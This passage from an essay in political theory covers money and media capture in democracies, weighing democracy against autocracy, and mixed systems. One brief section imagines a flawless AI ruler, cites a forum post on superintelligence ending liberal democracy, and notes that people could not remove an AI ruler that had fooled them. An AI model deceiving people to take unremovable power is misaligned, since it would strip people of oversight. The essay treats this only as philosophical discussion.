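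Raising money also takes up politicians' time. In 2013 the Huffington Post published a model schedule that the Democratic Party's campaign committee had given new members of Congress. It set aside four hours a day for calling donors. The threat of spending may influence politicians as much as the spending itself. In 2024 Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a critic of the industry, in a Senate primary in California, and she lost. The advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency. Fairshake started 2026 with $193 million, which may discourage other candidates from criticizing the industry.

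Agenda control is hard to measure because it concerns proposals that never come up. Referendums give some idea of it, because citizens can put a question on the ballot themselves. In 2020, 61 per cent of Florida's voters approved a minimum wage of $15 an hour, which the state legislature had declined to pass. Congress had not raised the federal minimum wage since 2009.

Researchers have measured the effects of a few government attempts to reduce the role of money in politics. A reform in Brazil limited spending by candidates for mayor, with stricter limits in some towns than in otherwise similar ones. Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz, Frederico Finan and Carlos Varjão found that stricter limits brought in more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made it harder for sitting mayors to win re-election. They found no clear effect on schools or health care in the short run.

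Seattle has given every resident four $25 vouchers to donate to local candidates since 2017. Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen estimated that the number of donors more than quadrupled and the number of candidates rose by 86 per cent. The vouchers don't restrict outside groups, and Amazon gave one such group about $1.5 million in 2019, though most of the candidates it backed lost. Both reforms seem to have made it easier to run for office, but there is little evidence yet that they changed what governments do.

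### The price of a television channel

Politicians who want to escape the voters' judgement have often spent money to influence the news. The best record of what this costs comes from Peru. In the 1990s Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service for President Alberto Fujimori, bribed judges, opposition politicians and the owners of newspapers and television channels. He kept receipts, made some of the owners sign contracts, and secretly filmed many of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), by the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, uses these records to compare the bribes paid to each group.

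Montesinos paid judges about $250,000 a month in total, politicians less than $300,000, and television channels more than $3 million. One channel received $1.5 million a month, about five times as much as all the politicians together. A typical politician received slightly more than a typical judge, and a typical television owner received about a hundred times as much as a typical politician. In return, the owners let Montesinos decide what their news programmes reported about politics.

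McMillan and Zoido infer that television was the check Montesinos feared most, and they explain why it cost him so much to control. After the 2000 election Fujimori's side held 52 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed nine more for a majority. If one politician asked for too much, he could try another, which kept the price down. But he needed every television channel, because a single independent one could broadcast to the whole country what the others were hiding. Each owner could hold out for a high price.

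The prices are an imperfect measure of importance, however. Television owners were rich, so a sum that would tempt a judge meant little to them. Judges may also have accepted less because Fujimori had already weakened the courts' independence. He had closed Congress and dismissed many judges in 1992, and many of those who remained held temporary posts that the government could end. Independent judges might have demanded much more or refused bribes altogether.

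What happened next supports McMillan and Zoido's interpretation. Montesinos had not bothered to buy Canal N, a small cable news channel that few Peruvians could afford. On 14 September 2000 it broadcast a video of him handing $15,000 to an opposition congressman who had switched sides. Other channels showed it too, and two days later Fujimori announced new elections. In November he resigned by fax from Japan.

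### How much the news changes votes

It is hard to measure how a news channel affects voters because people choose channels that suit their opinions. Gregory Martin and Ali Yurukoglu (2017) addressed this problem in the United States by comparing places where Fox News, which leans to the right, had different channel numbers. People watch a cable channel more if it has a low number, since they reach it sooner when flicking through, and cable companies had assigned the numbers largely without regard to local politics. Where Fox News had a low number, people watched more of it and voted Republican more often. Watching an extra two and a half minutes a week raised the Republican vote share by about 0.3 percentage points among the viewers affected.

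Martin and Yurukoglu then built a model of how people choose channels and how their opinions shift as they watch. They estimated that without Fox News, the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been about half a point lower in 2000 and more than six points lower in 2008. The 2008 effect would be enough to decide most recent presidential elections, but the estimate depends on the model's assumptions about how opinions build up over time. The 2000 estimate is easier to trust because Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan had found a similar effect by a different method.

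Campaign contact hardly moves votes because it lasts only a few minutes, people know its purpose is to win their vote, and the other side is usually campaigning too. News can move votes because a viewer may spend hundreds of hours a year with a channel they trust, and hear little from anyone who disagrees. In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla paid about 300 regular Fox viewers to watch CNN, a rival channel, for up to seven hours a week. After a month, the viewers knew more about stories that Fox had barely covered, and some of their opinions had shifted. Most of the change faded after the payments stopped, and most of the viewers went back to Fox.

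Government control of most channels is more dangerous than competition among channels with different biases, which at least gives voters a chance to hear about a government's failures. Before Russia's 1999 parliamentary election, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about a quarter of the population couldn't receive it. Ruben Enikolopov, Maria Petrova and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya estimated that access to NTV cut the governing party's vote by about nine percentage points. In 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took over the channel.

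A government can also win over the press without bribes or censors, by choosing where to advertise. Adam Szeidl and Ferenc Szucs (2021) compared state advertising in Hungary with newspapers' coverage of corruption. When a businessman close to Fidesz bought an outlet, it received more state advertising and published less about government corruption. The reverse happened in 2015, when Lajos Simicska, a media owner and old friend of Viktor Orbán, fell out with him. Simicska's outlets lost their state advertising and began to report more corruption scandals. Private advertisers had no such reason to change their spending then, so audience size is an unlikely explanation for the pattern.

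State advertising is legal and each contract looks like an ordinary purchase, so this kind of capture is hard to prove in court. It also grew in 2018, when owners friendly to the government handed more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. Yet Orbán lost in 2026. Péter Magyar had become famous two years earlier through an interview with Partizán, an independent YouTube channel. In both Peru and Hungary, the government controlled most of the channels with large audiences, but a small one outside its control badly damaged it. Hungarian voters could also see for themselves that prices had risen and hospitals were in poor shape.

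### When a captured democracy stops being one

Where a few people rule, they often control money and news openly. In 1297 the leading families of Venice restricted membership of the Great Council, which chose the city's officials, and they later registered noble births in a Golden Book to settle who qualified. They also kept the most profitable overseas trade for themselves. In 2016 Xi Jinping told journalists at China's state media that their outlets must bear the party's surname. Some modern autocrats hide their control. Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman call them "spin dictators" and count Fujimori among them. They argue that people discount what an obvious censor tells them but may believe a channel that seems independent.

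The influence of rich donors and owners is a poor reason to prefer an oligarchy or an autocracy, which gives a few people the same advantages by right. But it can make a democracy more like them. Voters can remove politicians but not the donors those politicians depend on. If every serious candidate needs the same donors, a change of government will not change the policies those donors agree on.

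The American tax rule on "carried interest" may be an example. It lets managers of investment funds pay a lower rate on much of their income than they would if it counted as salary. Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden all promised to end it, but it survived their presidencies with a small change in 2017. On this question, a few thousand people with good lobbyists have prevailed over elected governments. This is the defence of income that Winters describes. A country can be captured in this way on one question and still have real democratic competition over nearly everything else, as Florida's vote on the minimum wage shows.

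Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way offer a stricter test for the system as a whole. They call a country "competitive authoritarian" when its elections are real but the government abuses the state to gain such an advantage in money, media and law that its opponents can't compete on anything like equal terms. The opposition sometimes wins anyway. What matters is whether dissatisfied people can find out what their rulers have done, put up a candidate who would do something else, and win if enough people agree.

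In the United States, critics of the rich still run and sometimes win, and a hostile press reports on every president. Peru had failed this test by 2000. It had a Congress, courts, several private television channels and an election that year, but President Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, had bribed the main channels. After the vote, he bribed opposition members of Congress to give Fujimori the majority that voters had denied him. International observers would not endorse the election, and Fujimori's opponent, Alejandro Toledo, withdrew from the second round.

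## What follows when the criteria conflict?

Mobutu's Zaire is easy to reject because it did badly on every criterion. Most choices between systems are harder, because a change that improves a government in one respect often makes it worse in another.

Wide consultation takes time, and in a pandemic delay can cost lives. *Differences in NPI strategies against COVID-19* (Redlin, 2022) compared lockdowns and similar restrictions in 173 countries and found that democracies introduced them more slowly and made them milder. But *COVID-19 and democracy*, a review of this research, lists a study of 152 countries in which democracy did not predict how fast governments responded. A slower response may not be worse, either. According to *The value conflict between freedom and security*, elected politicians hesitate to limit freedoms partly because they know they will have to answer for it, and many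 people would want them to hesitate. An autocracy that acts quickly can also be slow to learn. In January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new disease.

Protecting minorities can make votes less equal. If the reservoir town had required a two-thirds majority, the farms would have been safe, since only 59 per cent of voters chose the upper valley. But 1,300 people would then have overruled 1,900, and each vote against the dam would have counted for as much as two votes in favour. Estlund (2009), in *Reply to Commentators*, doubts that a group has a complaint merely because it keeps losing. A party that wants rule by priests may lose every election, and few people think the rules should give it a better chance. In Estlund's view, the wrong done to a persistent minority is that the laws are unjust, so giving it extra power makes sense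 only if the laws would become more just. Someone who values an equal say for its own sake could reply that people who can never affect a result have no real say.

Giving experts independence creates a similar problem. A central banker whom politicians can't sack is free to raise interest rates just before an election. But voters can't sack the banker either, even if the rise was a mistake.

### The price of agreement

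The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treat some of these conflicts as a trade-off between two costs. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they consider how many members of a group should have to agree before it acts.

One cost is that of being overruled, known as an external cost. It is highest when any single member can act for everyone. If anybody could order road repairs at public expense, people would have their own streets repaired and the town would spend far too much on roads. The cost falls as more people have to agree, and it reaches zero under unanimity, because everyone has a veto.

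The other cost is the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement. It rises slowly at first, because a member who asks too much can be replaced. It rises steeply near unanimity, because everyone's consent is essential and each person can hold out for a high price, as Peru's television owners did.

Buchanan and Tullock argue that a rational person would choose the rule with the lowest total cost. This table gives invented costs for a council of ten.

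| Members who must agree | Cost of agreement | Cost of being overruled on street lamps | Total for street lamps | Cost of being overruled on demolishing homes | Total for demolishing homes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 13 | 240 | 241 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | **11** | 140 | 144 |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 80 | 89 |
| 6 | 12 | 3 | 15 | 56 | 68 |
| 8 | 26 | 1 | 27 | 20 | **46** |
| 10 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

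Three members should be enough to approve a street lamp, but demolishing homes should require eight. A group therefore has reason to use different rules for different matters, and to write them down in a constitution before particular disputes arise. Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority, and little difference between requiring 51 per cent and requiring 49. But if 49 per cent were enough, one group could order the dam and another could cancel it on the same day.

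Like Rae's case for majority rule, the theory assumes that people don't know which side they will be on later. Buchanan and Tullock concede that it has little relevance to a society split into hostile classes or religions, where people can predict the coalitions and one of them dominates. In Northern Ireland in 1921, unionists had good reason to want simple majority rule and nationalists to want a veto. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that critics doubt whether any real society is uncertain enough for the argument to work. The theory also leaves out fairness. The shopkeeper who always agrees with the six families is never overruled, but still objects to their power.

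Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025), in *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, tested whether people choose rules as the theory predicts. They put 85 people into 17 groups of five, and each group had to agree on a point on a grid. Every player had a different favourite point and started each round with $30. Players lost money for each unit of distance between their favourite point and the group's choice, which represented the cost of being overruled. The group also paid a fee for each vote its proposer collected, which represented the cost of agreement. Before each round, the players learned both charges and voted on how many of the five would have to say yes. The table shows the average number they wanted.

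| Loss per unit of distance | Fee of $0.50 per vote | Fee of $1 per vote | Fee of $2 per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 2.78 | 2.49 | 2.18 |
| $0.25 | 3.06 | 2.53 | 2.16 |
| $0.50 | 3.66 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Players wanted stricter rules when votes were cheap and when a bad result would cost them more, as the theory predicts. But with a $2 fee, the size of the possible loss made little difference. No group chose unanimity.

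Groups with easier rules earned more, mainly because they paid fewer fees. The earnings figures may be unreliable, since two of the averages are higher than the $150 that five players could earn together in a round. Players also chose their rule before they saw where anyone's favourite point was, so nobody could know who would be outvoted. The theory requires this uncertainty, but people who write real constitutions often lack it. The experiment supports the claim that people respond to both costs, but it can't show that a divided country would agree on a rule.

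### Four ways to reach a verdict

Buchanan and Tullock could add their two costs because the same person bears both. Decision quality and fairness have no common unit, so anyone comparing whole systems needs another way to combine them. Suppose a well-run autocracy and an ordinary democracy get these invented marks out of ten.

| Criterion | Well-run autocracy | Ordinary democracy |
|---|---|---|
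| Decision quality | 9 | 6 |
| Buy-in | 8 | 6 |
| Fairness | 1 | 7 |
| Broad consideration | 6 | 7 |
| Preventing self-serving rule | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 32 | 33 |

Someone who judges only by results, as Arneson does, would drop the fairness criterion, and the autocracy would win by 31 to 26. Arneson (2019), in *Reconsidering Nondemocratic Political Regimes*, defends this approach with the case of five strangers roped together high on a mountain, three of them experienced climbers and two beginners. Arneson thinks the three may rightly take charge, because nobody has a right to a vote that puts other people in danger. But the beginners can see who has climbed before, whereas citizens disagree about who the experts are. Like Plato's ship, the case also assumes that everyone agrees on the destination.

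Arneson also imagines a state in which one party rules alone but follows nearly all of the philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice. It protects free speech, improves the lives of the worst off and lets any talented person rise within the party. Judged by results alone, it would be better than a democracy that treated its poor badly. Arneson doesn't expect such a state to exist, and he supports democracy because of its results. He admits that the party might need to keep disloyal people out of the army's top posts, and says it should give up power if it could survive only by unjust repression. But a party that allows free speech and would give up power rather than jail its opponents is close to being one that people can remove.

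Another approach is to give every criterion a weight and add up the marks. With equal weights, the democracy wins by one point. If decision quality counts double, the autocracy wins by 41 to 39. The result therefore depends on the weights, and reasonable people will choose different ones. A person can make the choice less arbitrary by asking how much national income they would give up for an equal vote. Even so, adding up marks assumes that good enough policies can make up for having no say at all, which some people reject.

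Those people may prefer to set a minimum on each criterion. If a system needs at least four marks on everything, the autocracy fails because it has only one mark for fairness. But a miserable democracy with four marks on every criterion would pass, and so rank above the autocracy. A minimum also doesn't help a country where every available system falls short, such as one coming out of a civil war. It seems best suited to ruling out disasters, like famine or the persecution of a minority, and much less useful for choosing between two tolerable governments.

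In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009), Estlund applies the criteria in order instead of weighing them on a common scale. He first rules out any system whose justification a reasonable person could reject, then picks the remaining system most likely to make just decisions. Reasonable doubts count even when they are mistaken, but objections from people who are crazy or vicious, or who believe their race should rule others, do not. Estlund argues that even if the pope knew God's will, it would be wrong to force atheists to obey on that basis.

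Rule by the wise fails Estlund's first step because reasonable people can doubt that any particular ruler is wise. An equal vote passes because it gives no one more power than anyone else. A coin toss passes too, but Estlund thinks voters who have discussed a question will do better than chance.

Estlund uses juries to explain why people should obey decisions that turn out to be wrong. A jailer who frees a convict he believes to be innocent acts wrongly, and so does a vigilante who punishes someone the jury acquitted, even if they are right about the facts. The trial deserves respect because it tends to reach the right verdict and people with very different views can see that it does. Estlund thinks the same is true of democratic laws, unless they are too unjust. He also answers Simmons's view that authority requires consent. Estlund argues that if it would be wrong to refuse consent to such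 a system, refusing doesn't free anyone from its authority.

On this theory, a well-run autocracy has no right to rule, even if it governs better than every democracy. Lister (2010) explains in *Liberal Foundations of Democratic Authority* that the theory is therefore concerned only with good decisions, though it limits who may make them, and is not a compromise between equality and good decisions.

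The theory's weak point is deciding who counts as reasonable. Lister argues that people near the edge of any proposed group are likely to draw its boundary elsewhere. He also asks why libertarians, who object to taxing some people to help others, can't block such taxes if reasonable doubts can block rule by the wise. Estlund could reply that only the way of making decisions has to pass the test, not each law. A defender of autocracy could then say that reasonable people also doubt elections. If no system passes, the theory needs some other way to choose, and Lister thinks people would reasonably disagree about that too.

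### Insurance against bad rulers

The marks in the table describe an autocracy that is already well run. But someone choosing a system for a country also has to live with later rulers. Francis Fukuyama, quoted in Democracy Digest's *China’s ‘bad emperor’ returns*, calls this an old problem in Chinese history. A dictatorship with few checks can do amazing things under a leader like Lee Kuan Yew, but nothing limits the damage when a bad emperor takes power.

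Suppose, for illustration, that a good autocrat is worth 10 to the country, a bad one −30, and a democracy a steady 4. If *p* is the chance that an autocrat is good, autocracy is worth 10*p* − 30(1 − *p*) on average, which exceeds democracy's 4 only when *p* is above 85 per cent. Even at 85 per cent, the chance of three good rulers in a row is only about 61 per cent (0.85³). The two systems are then worth the same on average, but a cautious person would still choose democracy, just as people buy fire insurance although it costs them slightly more on average than fires do. Knowing that the present ruler is good doesn't help much, because choosing autocracy also means accepting that ruler's successors.

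Several assumptions carry this result, and changing any one of them changes how sure we have to be about autocrats.

| Assumption | Autocracy is better if the chance of a good ruler is above |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | 85% |
| A bad autocrat is worth −10 instead of −30 | 70% |
| A good autocrat is worth 20 instead of 10 | 68% |
| One democracy in ten collapses and is worth −30 | about 77% |
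| After one bad autocrat, all later ones are bad (counting three reigns) | about 92% |

A defender of autocracy could argue that bad rulers do less harm if senior colleagues can remove them, which the Chinese Communist Party tried to arrange after Mao. Defenders can also point to China's growth since 1978 as evidence that good autocrats are worth much more than 10. And the steady 4 is too high for democracies, because some of them break down.

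The best defence of autocracy is that careful selection can make *p* higher than it is under hereditary rule, where the choice of ruler is a gamble. A party that tests its officials for thirty years before promoting them might choose well 95 per cent of the time. Autocracy would then be worth 8 on average, twice as much as democracy. But even at 95 per cent, the chance of ten good rulers in a row is only about 60 per cent, and Xi himself rose through decades of such tests.

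The last row of the table is the hardest for the defender to answer. A bad ruler who controls promotions can fill the party with people like himself and abolish the term limit that would have ended his rule. Nobody can measure these values well enough to settle the question, but famines under bad autocrats have killed tens of millions, and results vary more among autocracies than among democracies, so the example seems roughly right. The argument is strongest for countries that already have a stable democracy, and weaker for a country whose elections have repeatedly led to civil war, because such a country cannot get the steady 4.

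### A ruler who is never wrong

Safeguards against bad rule would have no value as insurance under a ruler who always makes the best decision, never takes anything for personal gain, and will have equally good successors. Some recent discussion imagines this ruler as an AI, and a commenter on the forum post *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* asks why anyone would bind a benevolent superintelligence with rules.

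By definition, the flawless ruler does best on decision quality, broad consideration and preventing self-serving rule. Buy-in would depend on whether people knew how good the ruler was. Any remaining case for democracy has to rest mostly on fairness.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are not free if someone else could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Arneson tests this with a troll under a bridge who could stop anyone from crossing but is firmly disposed never to do so, and everybody knows it. On Pettit's account, the troll still dominates the people who cross. But Pettit also says that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and Arneson points out that they could do this with the troll.

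The flawless ruler resembles the troll. Ingham's objection to arbitrary power is also much weaker here, because nobody can gain by flattering such a ruler. Kolodny could still object that the ruler, like the ascetic warriors, stands above everyone else. It is hard to say how much that matters when nobody suffers from it in any way, and people's intuitions differ.

Mill also objected that people under a perfect despot would become passive because they never manage their own affairs. Brennan, by contrast, thinks that politics usually makes people worse. Even if Mill is right, passivity is a bad result, so a ruler who never made mistakes would foresee it and let people decide many things for themselves.

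The strongest objection still standing is that "the best decision" often has no agreed meaning. Even a ruler who knew everything about the three valleys would have to favour some townspeople's values over others' when choosing between the water and the farms. A ruler who avoided this by asking everybody and giving each answer equal weight would be holding a vote. The remaining case for democracy is therefore strongest on questions of value and weak on questions of fact, and it may not outweigh a large number of lives.

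Outside the example, fallible people would have to decide whether a candidate was flawless, and they could not remove one who had fooled them.

### Mixed systems

Most serious alternatives to ordinary democracy try to get some of the competence of rule by a few without all of the risk. In *The China Model* (2015), the political theorist Daniel A. Bell defends a system in which villages hold elections and top officials are selected, rising through examinations and years of running towns and provinces. He argues that villagers know the candidates and the problems, whereas national policy needs more expertise and affects people who can't vote, such as future generations. Arneson notes that Bell doesn't claim China lives up to this ideal.

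Bell's officials would have more experience of government than many elected presidents, which should improve decision quality. The system would be fairer than inherited power but less fair than elections. Broad consideration would be better in the villages than at the top. Buy-in would depend heavily on results. Bell has suggested a referendum to show that people accept the system, but people born later would have had no say in it, and if they could vote again to end the system, they could remove the rulers after all.

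The system is weakest at preventing self-serving rule, because no one outside the top leadership can discipline its members. The leaders also control the elections below them. Monica Martinez-Bravo, Gerard Padró i Miquel, Nancy Qian and Yang Yao (2022) argue that China's government introduced village elections when it was too weak to supervise village officials itself, and reduced the villages' autonomy once it was stronger.

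Choosing lawmakers by lot keeps more of democracy's equality. In 2014, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposed replacing elected parliaments with assemblies of about 300 randomly chosen people. Each assembly would be responsible for one subject, such as health or farming, and its members would hear from experts before deciding. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore also defends assemblies chosen by lot, but wants other citizens to be able to propose laws and demand referendums.

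Members of such an assembly have good reason to learn about a question, unlike a voter with one ballot among millions. They would need no campaign donors, and a random sample would include far more working-class people than Congress does. The sample could still miss small groups. If forty people lived on the eleven farms, an assembly of fifty drawn from the town's 5,000 residents would have about a two-in-three chance of including none of them, so the farmers would also need a right to be heard. Many people turn down an invitation to serve, so the members may be more interested in politics than the public is.

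Choosing officials by lottery gives everyone an equal chance of power, but the people not chosen can't vote them out, so somebody would have to watch for bribes and job offers from lobbyists.

Most real assemblies have only advised, which avoids much of this difficulty. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens recommended legalising abortion, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. In 2024, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on families and care that came out of another assembly's work. If that assembly had been able to make law on its own, it might have changed the constitution against the wishes of most voters.

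Democracies most often mix systems of government by leaving some decisions to courts and central banks. In *Two Risks for Second-Order Democracy*, Vermeule (2013) discusses Jack Knight and James Johnson's argument that a democracy's main task is to choose which institution should make each kind of decision. Voters may reasonably leave some decisions to people they don't elect. Vermeule agrees that a democratic country doesn't need every part of its government to be democratic, but he sees two dangers. Voters might hand over too much, for instance to an emergency leader who refuses to give the power back, or they might refuse to let independent bodies do their work. In 406 BC, for example, the Athenian assembly condemned to death the generals who had won the naval battle of Arginusae for failing to rescue stranded sailors, though a storm had prevented it. The law required a jury trial, but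 the crowd shouted that "it is shocking not to let the people do whatever they wish".

Monetary policy suits this kind of delegation fairly well, because most people want low inflation and can see whether they have it. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) found that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and grew no more slowly, though countries that particularly dislike inflation may also be more likely to make their central banks independent. In Turkey, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who wanted lower interest rates, dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022.

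Independence is harder to defend when a central bank's decisions favour some people over others. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge quantities of bonds, which supported jobs but also raised the prices of shares and houses, benefiting people who already owned them. Central bankers have much more power than ordinary citizens, but this is tolerable because a parliament sets their goal and can change the law.

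Courts need independence for a different reason, to protect people who are outvoted. No measure like the inflation rate shows whether judges are doing well, and many of their cases depend on disputed values. Limited terms reduce the loss of accountability. Judges on Germany's constitutional court serve a single term of up to twelve years, so they do not have to seek reappointment, and elected politicians gradually replace them. Electing a judge takes a two-thirds majority, which normally forces parties to agree on candidates. That rule would not have protected Hungary, where Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats on its own.
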